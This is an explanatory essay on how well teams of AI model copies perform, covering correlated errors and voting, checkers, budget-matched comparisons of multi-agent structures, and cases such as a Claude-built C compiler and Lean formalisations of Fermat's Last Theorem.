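When every copy can read all the facts, a team can ask many of them the same question and take a vote. The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of picking the right one. If the voters err independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% with 101.

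Identical copies don't err independently. They learned the same misconceptions in training, so a question that misleads one will often mislead the others.

### What a thousand correlated opinions are worth

Suppose N copies each estimate how many days a project will take. Each estimate has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of σ², one for each copy, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each copy paired with each other copy. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

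σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This n is the effective number of copies. As N grows, n rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law with ρ in place of the serial fraction, so a correlation of 0.05 limits a team to the equivalent of 20 independent opinions, just as a serial fraction of 5% limits it to a speedup of 20.

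| Copies | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

With ρ = 0.2, the second copy adds two-thirds of an independent opinion, the eleventh adds about a tenth, and the 101st adds 0.002.

### Confident majorities that are wrong

Copies that don't communicate pick their tokens separately, so their errors on any one question are independent. Across questions, their errors are correlated because some questions mislead the model and others don't. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Each copy has a 90% chance of being right on 90 of them, but only a 30% chance on the other ten, which are misleading. One copy gets 84 questions right on average. A majority vote of a thousand copies gets practically all of the 90 right and all ten misleading questions wrong, and adding more copies won't raise the score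 above 90. On each misleading question, about 700 copies vote for the wrong answer and 300 for the right one, which someone who ignored the correlation would take as overwhelming evidence for the wrong answer.

Ding (2026) looked for majorities of this kind in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* In that study, 53 people put test questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 36% of those.

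On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, but the majority answer was right only 48% of the time. These two averages imply that ρ was at least about 0.6, so on these questions any number of copies was worth at most about 1.7 independent ones. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and this test didn't instruct it to reason step by step. With such instructions, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's confident majorities that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%.

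### Backups with the same fault

Engineers install a backup so that it can take over when the main system fails. Suppose each of the two fails on 1% of inputs. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

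With ρ = 0.3, both systems fail on about 0.3% of inputs, 31 times as often as if their failures were independent. With ρ = 1, the backup never helps. A second copy of a model protects against a crashed machine or an unlucky choice of token, since these need not affect both copies, but not against a misreading that every copy makes.

Backup programs written by different people can also fail on the same inputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem. Most of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of a million test inputs, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than if the failures had been independent. On a few inputs, as many as eight failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others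 had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The programmers shared only a specification and a similar education, whereas AI copies also share their weights.

### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. A model that marked other models' answers scored weaker models too highly, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

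Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Removing one model raised the accuracy of the majority vote in six of nine cases.

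Some of these items are ambiguous, which might explain part of the correlation. But on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8.

Open-ended requests have no correct answer, so researchers measure how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models each answer 100 such requests 50 times. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

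Jiang and colleagues compared their results with answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are. They found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20 to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models' answers are still unusually similar, but less so than the original comparison suggested.

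When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody has a good human baseline for requests like this. But the repetition matters for a team whether or not people are just as repetitive, because a thousand copies asked for ideas will mostly suggest the same few.

### Teams that fall short of their best member

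Combining opinions can also waste knowledge that only one member has. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked teams of four agents to rank 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the Moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about every item. The team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's own, and 82% more when the others knew which agent was the expert. Some teams consisted of four copies of one model, so the expert differed from its teammates only in its context.

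The transcripts suggest that the expert had so little influence because the other agents often proposed a position between the expert's and their own. Teams that did this more produced worse rankings, and errors also grew as teams expanded from two to eight members. But the habit of compromise also meant that an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little harm. These teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small, old models.

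Pappu and colleagues also had teams of four different and mostly stronger models discuss 100 questions from each of five standard tests. On four tests, the team scored 0.5 to 2 percentage points below its best member, which could easily be chance. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 10.5 points below. The paper's headline gaps of 6.3 to 41.1% are larger because they come from a stricter comparison, with the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at least one member answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, while the best member scored 29% and the team 28%.

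### When one correct answer is enough

A team could get the full 47.5% if it could recognise the correct answer even if only one member found it. This is possible for some work. For example, proof-checking software can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, and tests can show whether a program gives the right outputs.

If each copy has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N copies solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose p is 0.3 and every copy that fails makes the same mistake. A large team that votes will almost certainly choose the wrong answer, but ten copies with a reliable checker will find the right one 97% of the time.

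Correlation still lowers the chance of success, because p varies between problems and extra attempts at a hard problem mostly fail. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) models this by drawing each problem's success rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average success rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two attempts at the same problem is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that all n attempts fail is a product of n fractions:

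b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

For an average success rate of 10% and ρ = 0.2, a is 0.4 and b is 3.6. The table gives the share of problems that at least one copy solves.

| Copies | Same success rate on every problem | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 96% |

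Beyond ten copies, each tenfold increase removes roughly 60% of the remaining failures. A thousand attempts with a checker therefore still solve many more problems than a hundred, even at the ρ that makes a thousand opinions worth only five.

Repeated runs of real models fit this kind of curve well. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times each on a set of coding problems and tested predictions of how many problems each model would solve in all five runs. Predictions that treated the runs as independent, with one success rate for all problems, were off by about 34 percentage points. The beta model was off by about 1 point when fitted to all five runs, and by 2.3 points when fitted to only two.

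Some problems may be beyond a model's ability, and no number of copies will solve those. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports such problems even for a group of 67 different models from 21 developers, which all failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A standard calculation based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Chen proves that the correlation between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails, so a low ρ doesn't guarantee that at least one model will succeed. The test format also matters, because listing the answer options allows lucky guesses. When Chen left the options out of GPQA Diamond questions, the models all failed on 12.7%. A stronger model may solve some of these problems, but more copies of the same models probably won't.

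The checker also has to be reliable. Suppose incomplete tests let through 1% of wrong programs, and a thousand copies try a problem that none of them can solve. About ten wrong programs will pass, and the team will almost certainly think it has succeeded. A proof checker is much less likely to accept a wrong proof, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

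### How much varied prompts, roles and models help

The easiest way to make copies differ is to change their instructions. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the correlation between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. But Kohli made each change for all nine judges at once, so the experiment didn't test giving each copy a different prompt.

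*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents that voted on questions from seven tests, using three small open models. Some teams used prompts that gave each agent a different role, such as expert mathematician or careful logician, some mixed the models, and some did both.

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
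|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different roles | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different roles and models | 2 | 76.9% |

Different roles alone added only half a point to the best accuracy, while mixing models added six points. The second comparison favours the mixed teams, because the score for identical agents is an average over the three models. A mixed team may do better partly because it includes the strongest model, so a fairer test would compare it with 16 copies of that model.

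Giving copies different roles can change how they write without changing what they get wrong. On ARC, a test of school science, different roles varied the agents' written reasoning more than different models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for originality made answers more varied when the task was to produce metaphors. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

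Using models from different developers lowers ρ somewhat. In Kohli's data, the correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. In one of Chen's tests, it was 0.53 and 0.46. Gorbett and colleagues, who read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal states, found a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, which would raise the limit on the effective number of copies from 2.8 to 3.8. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the internal states and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

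The formula for two models shows why, since two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose a model with a 10% error rate needs a checker. Both will be wrong on 4.2% of questions if the checker is a related model with the same error rate and ρ = 0.36, and on 5.1% if it is an unrelated model with a 20% error rate and ρ = 0.26. The more similar checker is therefore the better choice.

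Developers could also make copies differ by training them further. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and that today's copies have the same weakness. But because neural networks are easier to alter than brains, he expects further training to eventually let AI teams think more diversely than human teams. By the same formula, such training would help with checking only if it did not make the copies much less accurate.

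## One copy or several on the same budget

A team of five copies usually reads and writes several times as much text as one copy, so when the team does better, the extra text may be the whole reason.

Suppose an agent repairs a faulty program 30% of the time, and tests show whether the repair works. Three agents working separately will produce at least one good repair 66% of the time. One agent that makes three fresh attempts in a row will do exactly as well. The team finishes sooner but is no better at repairing programs. Comparing the team with one agent's single attempt would wrongly suggest that it is better.

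A fair test therefore gives one agent as many tokens as the whole team, to use for longer reasoning, checking or new attempts. Both sides need the same tools and, apart from the instructions for teamwork, the same prompts, because advice such as "test the result before you finish" can help a lone agent just as much. With equal tokens, the two sides can still differ in how long they take and how much money they use, since rereading old text costs less per token than writing new text.

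### Spending more on a team or on one agent

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares two ways of spending more on a task: adding agents and raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Vals AI, a firm that tests models, had OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked alone and as a lead with up to five other agents at once, and at two levels of reasoning effort. The score is the share of an application's tests that pass.

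| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | One agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | One agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | One agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
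| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | One agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant, and the team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent. Nobody ran a single Sol agent at the team's cost of $3.07 per application, but Sol's two single-agent results allow a rough estimate. Such an agent would score 83.5% if the score rises in a straight line with cost, or 85.3% if each doubling of cost adds the same number of points. The team's 84.9% lies between these estimates, so the extra money alone could explain the gain. The team was faster, though, as a single agent at maximum effort took about three times as long.

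Opus's teams were slower than its single agents. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel agents within minutes, while Opus's lead usually wrote a shared plan first and then sent out builders and testers in waves. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents reread a median of 224 million tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent. Each setup ran only once, and the results are uncertain enough that the maximum-effort Opus team could have a real advantage of up to 8 points. But a single Opus agent at medium effort came within two points of that team for a thirtieth of the cost.

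### Five structures on six sets of tasks

The largest attempt to hold budgets constant is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared five structures:

- one agent working alone, for at most 10 steps
- three independent agents, whose results a program combines at the end
- three agents under a lead, which assigns work and reviews the results in up to five rounds
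- three agents that debate as equals for three rounds
- a hybrid, with a lead and some direct messages between the other agents

The December 2025 preprint covered 180 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four sets of tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 260 combinations and six sets of tasks. The table gives average success rates for three of the structures.

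| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Agents under a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

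The often-quoted 81% gain is the rise from 35% to 63% on financial analysis. One agent can study a company's revenue while others study its costs and its market, and a lead can then combine their findings. In PlanCraft, each action changes the materials available for the next, so the actions must be done in order, like the serial work that limits speedup in Amdahl's law. All four kinds of team did 39 to 70% worse there than one agent. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

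Kim and colleagues state that all the structures had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their other figures do not fit this. A lone agent could take up to 10 steps, while three debating agents could take 27 between them and three agents under a lead could take 45. The lone agent averaged 7.2 turns, and the teams averaged between 11.4 and 44.3. Agents under a lead succeeded about as often overall as a lone agent (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

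If the teams did use more tokens, their gain on financial analysis is less impressive, because a single agent given three times as many tokens might also have answered more questions. Their losses on PlanCraft are then more convincing, since they did worse despite the larger budget.

### What a 17-fold error means

The preprint also reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and agents under a lead by a factor of 4.4. It defines error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by one agent's. The figures cannot be that ratio, because one agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.9. The overall success rates give ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for agents under a lead.

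*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes the same figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The revised preprint keeps the ratio of failure rates as a separate measure and calls 17.2 and 4.4 "trace-level" amplification, which the researchers calculated from records of the agents' work. Independent agents are therefore not 17 times as likely to fail as one agent.

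A lead did catch some mistakes. Single agents overlooked something established earlier in the task in 16 to 25% of cases, compared with 24% for teams of independent agents and 8% for teams under a lead. But more communication channels also brought coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 1.8% of cases under a lead and 12.4% in the hybrid teams.

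### The 45% threshold

According to both versions of the preprint, extra agents stop helping once one agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold comes from an equation that the researchers fitted to all their results. In the revised version, the predicted benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. The position of the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

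The evidence that returns fall at all is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. Results from the same set of tasks tend to resemble one another, so 260 combinations from six sets are not 260 independent observations. When they allow for this, the p-value for falling returns rises from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not statistically significant. They call the threshold their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes this test shows instead that teams score higher on tasks where one agent also scores higher.

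The threshold did better in a separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But each combination had only 20 problems, so a typical success rate was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. In the Vals AI test, Sol's team improved on a single agent that already scored 77.6%, but the team spent more, and the score counts passed tests rather than completed tasks.

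Several of the preprint's claims became weaker as the researchers added data.

| Result | 180 combinations | 260 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on financial analysis under a lead | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Losses on PlanCraft | 39–70% | 39–70% |
| Coefficient for falling returns | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Variation in held-out results that the equation explains | 51% | 37% |
| Best structure chosen correctly | 87% | 87% |

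The 87% applies to held-out combinations from the same sets of tasks, where random choice would be right 20% of the time. The equation did worse with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, tested on web research. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid teams reached 39 to 44%, and another structure beat them with each model. The first preprint also claimed that the equation could predict results on an unfamiliar set of tasks, but the revision describes this as difficult. The journal version more fairly calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

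Results for the three newer models also show that teams can remain useful as models improve. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of the web research tasks alone and 48% in its best team, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These gains are larger than the average gain among the older models, although picking the best of four team structures after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. Even if the threshold is real, it depends on the task as well as the model, so a stronger model may still benefit from a team on harder tasks.

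### Searching code for flaws

Teams appeared to do much better in two Anthropic tests of finding software flaws, but neither comparison establishes an advantage on equal budgets. In the search for security flaws described earlier, the 45 agents with a shared forum needed about 102,000 tokens per flaw, compared with about 310,000 for the separate agents, but they used about four times as many tokens in total.

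Much of this difference came from the group's freedom to search outside the core code. If only flaws in the core code are counted, the group needed roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that measure, which is reasonable because one of the figures is based on only 21 flaws. The two methods found 12 flaws in common, more than half of what the separate agents found.

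The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so there was little sign that its members were running out of separate work. They reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which were valid and new. For a matched test, Anthropic would have to give separate agents the same number of tokens, freedom to search and final check as the group.

In October 2026, Anthropic tested "dynamic workflows" on a 116,000-line program in which it had hidden 70 bugs. In a dynamic workflow, the model writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of agents in parallel and checks their work before the user sees it (Anthropic, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*). One agent found 14 to 27 of the bugs per run, while the workflow consistently found 66, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*). The report gives no token counts and does not describe the budgets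 as matched. A workflow in this version can run up to 1,000 agents at once, so it may have used far more tokens than the single agent did.

A useful comparison would combine the findings of several separate runs. Suppose one run finds each bug with probability 0.3, or 21 of the 70 on average. If all the bugs are equally easy to find, eight runs would together find about 66. If some are much harder than others, so that the results of two runs have a correlation of 0.2, finding that many would take about 29 runs. A workflow that used fewer tokens than those runs would have shown a benefit from coordination, while one that used more would have shown that separate agents were a better use of tokens, provided that somebody could remove their duplicates and false alarms with little effort.

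### Two agents on one program

Pairs of coding agents offer a simpler test, because two agents have only one channel between them and little to queue for. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone. Similarly, the small coding teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied were typically slower than one agent when they chose their own tasks. A large team's message load cannot explain a loss with two agents, so the more likely causes are problems seen in those small teams, such as overwritten files and incompatible assumptions.

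Better rules for working together might reduce the loss. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues point out in *The Collaboration Gap* (2026) that researchers have rarely tested collaboration without a fixed communication protocol. The structures Kim and colleagues compared all prescribe who may talk to whom. A result from such a test therefore applies to one way of organising a team, and agents that fail under one protocol may succeed under another.

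### Which tasks gain from a team

In these experiments, the best predictor of whether a team does better than one agent is whether the agents can finish their parts without knowing each other's progress. Kim and colleagues also gave each set of tasks a complexity score from 0 to 1, but financial analysis and PlanCraft have almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419) and opposite results. The score is also a poor guide because it partly reflects how badly teams had done on those tasks.

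A team is also more likely to help when each agent's result is useful on its own and easy to check. For example, a confirmed bug is still a bug whatever the other agents find. But the parts of a web application can each work alone and still fail together, which is why Vals AI tests the finished application.

Several agents can help when the material does not fit into one context. At ten tokens per line, the 116,000-line program in the planted-bug test would be about 1.2 million tokens, more than Claude Fable 5.2 can hold at once. Even with an unlimited budget, one agent would have to read it in stages and rely on notes about the earlier parts. Several agents can each keep a different part in context, which helps with bugs that lie within one part but less with bugs that depend on two parts.

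The number of tools is a less reliable guide. The first preprint reported that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools, but in the revision this effect is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of task sets. On Workbench, which has 16 tools, the most of any set, debating agents scored 66% and a single agent scored 63%.

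## How teams of tens to ten thousand copies have been organised

In early 2026, sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a chip. The copies had no leader and could not message one another. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how they worked and where they got stuck.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

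An agent claimed a task by writing a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git rejected the later claim, and that agent had to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, sent back its own and deleted its claim. A new session then began with an empty context, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

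Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because agents will work towards whatever the tests measure. Each agent could run a quick sample of 1% or 10% of them. An agent kept the same sample from run to run so that it could see whether a change had broken something. Samples differed between agents, so the team covered all the tests. With hundreds of tests failing for different reasons, each agent picked a different one to work on.

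This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it is in effect one giant test, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, getting no further than one agent would have.

Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established C compiler. Each test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that remainder, and the agent could narrow it down by giving some of the files back to GCC. If one file in 4,096 was at fault, halving the set of possible files each time would find it in 12 builds. Because the selection was random, identical copies worked on different files and found different bugs, much as random choice lets identical processors elect a leader. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler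 handled a particular pair of files, and finding these took a separate search.

The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build Linux for three families of chips. It passes 99% of most test suites. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed (Willison 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). But the programs the compiler produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off, and towards the end new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several such weaknesses and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability. More copies of the same model would probably not have helped.

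### Groups of 10 to 80 agents building games

It is much harder to write a test for whether a game is good than for whether a compiler works. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which become part of the game only when someone merges them.

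The share of requests that were merged fell as groups grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, about a dozen per agent, and left most of them unmerged. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Anthropic also measured how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. An agent that wrote 80% of its only file would score 0.2. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but their typical agent wrote nearly everything in the files it worked on, so there was little code to conflict over. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its requests while also sharing a relatively large amount of code.

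None of this produced a good game. The games did not run at human speed, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. One version of the instructions called for a team of play testers, but an agent that plays at machine speed may not notice that a person could not keep up. A group can also have a high merged share and still build a game that nobody can play, because the merged share measures only whether agents can combine their work.

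### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that only specialists can follow. A computer can check such a proof only after somebody rewrites it in a language such as Lean, with every step spelled out.

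In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete version of the proof in Lean. Dozens of agents running an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 had written it in 11 days in August. They produced about 6 billion tokens, and the proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated one another's work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Its shared record is a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and any other agent could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement had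 a plain-language description so that agents could search for results to reuse. Statements and proofs were in separate files, which kept agents from editing the same text.

The graph resembles the one computer scientists draw for dependent steps, where a program has to wait for any number it needs from another program. The dependencies in a proof are looser, because an agent working in Lean can use a lemma (a smaller theorem on the way to a larger one) before anyone has proved it, as long as its statement is fixed. One agent can therefore work on the end of an argument while others are still proving the beginning.

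A false lemma can ruin everything built on it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before others worked on it, which caught several false ones early. They also corrected one another's plans. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma another agent had expected to take a few days depended on a theorem expected to take months. But the agents predicted their own speed poorly. On the fifth morning, they allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part of the proof, and they finished it that evening.

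The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish one major theorem soon. Lean checked the result, as did two external checkers, one of which also confirmed that the theorem in the file was the standard statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The extra checks were sensible, since a bug in Lean let it accept a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem, as the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

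### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me and without a researcher to direct them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team finished in 28.7 hours. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier run, and its proof was a seventh as long.

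One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to ask the lead when a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database, which used transactions to handle simultaneous changes from all of them. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own Git branch, and a grader checked what the agent submitted to the main branch. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

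The database reduced the lead's workload. If every helper had instead sent the lead one 100-token question an hour, the lead would have had to read about 2.9 million tokens over the run, nearly three times what fits in its context.

Hardware was an earlier limit. A single machine shared by all the agents reached capacity at about 100 of them, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this, but the agents then needed the database to see one another's work.

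The November team also started with a good deal of help. Anthropic gave it:

- a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem itself and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description
- the definitions that those statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof
- 47 lemmas that the earlier team had already proved

One hard lemma can rest on thousands of easier ones, so comparing 47 lemmas with 29,500 theorems may understate the lemmas' importance. The milestones also defined the top-level division of the problem, a kind of work that many agents cannot easily speed up.

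The November team was about nine times as fast as the September one, but nobody can say how much of this came from having more agents, because the model was also newer, the tools were different, and part of the work was already done. Each agent wrote about 2 million tokens on average, which takes 5.4 hours at the 103 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5.2. That is less than a fifth of the run. The agents spent the rest of the time reading, running Lean or waiting. If much of it was waiting, a team of 500 might have finished almost as soon.

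### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest team so far worked on an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach speeds that grow without bound in a finite time.

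On 1 September, OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message agents in their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

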